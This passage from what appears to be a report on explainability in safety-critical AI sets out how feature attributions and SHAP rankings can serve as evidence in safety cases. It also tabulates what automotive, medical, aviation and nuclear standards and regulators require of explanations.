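Software might also use attributions to look for errors. In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee feed the attributions for a reactor diagnosis into a second classifier that judges whether the diagnosis is trustworthy. One advantage is that developers can measure how many wrong diagnoses this classifier catches. To be worth including in a safety case, the second classifier would have to catch errors that the diagnostic model's own confidence score misses. It would also need testing on faults absent from its training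 data, since a new fault could produce a pattern of attributions similar to those it was trained on.

### What standards and regulators require

Priyadershi and colleagues note that safety standards describe the results developers must achieve but do not prescribe methods. The requirements for explanations are therefore mostly indirect. The table draws on their account of the driving standards and Gigiu's account of the rules for medical software.

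| Document | Applies to | Requirement relevant to explanations |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Safety analysis must identify AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies. The document treats explainability as a safety-related property |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Intended functions of road vehicles | Developers must identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour |
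| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Health software in the NHS | Suppliers and users must keep a hazard log and a safety case and monitor the software in use. Neither standard defines evidence about how an AI model reaches its output |
| Good Machine Learning Practice | Medical devices in the US, Canada and the UK | Guidance on the joint performance of people and AI, and on clear information for users |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | High-risk AI systems | Transparency, and information for the organisations that deploy the system |

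ISO/PAS 8800 is the most specific about techniques. The possible methods of analysis it lists include counterfactual analysis and causal Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects as linked probabilities, but neither method produces a sensor ranking.

A ranking of inputs can contribute more under the medical rules. Jia and colleagues derived three objectives from documents by the US Food and Drug Administration and an international forum of device regulators: good performance, technically correct software, and outputs that are clinically meaningful for the intended use. A ranking helps with the third, because doctors can compare the inputs that influence the model with the ones they would consider themselves. Jia and colleagues measure performance with ordinary tests and see no role for explanations in showing that the software is correct.

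In aviation, EASA's proposals add the declared operational domain discussed in the previous section, which a ranking cannot define. For nuclear plants, Wang and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has identified the trustworthiness of AI as a research area for its decisions, which still falls short of requiring explanations. A developer who submits a SHAP ranking to any of these regulators therefore has to state which claim it supports and provide other evidence for the remaining claims.
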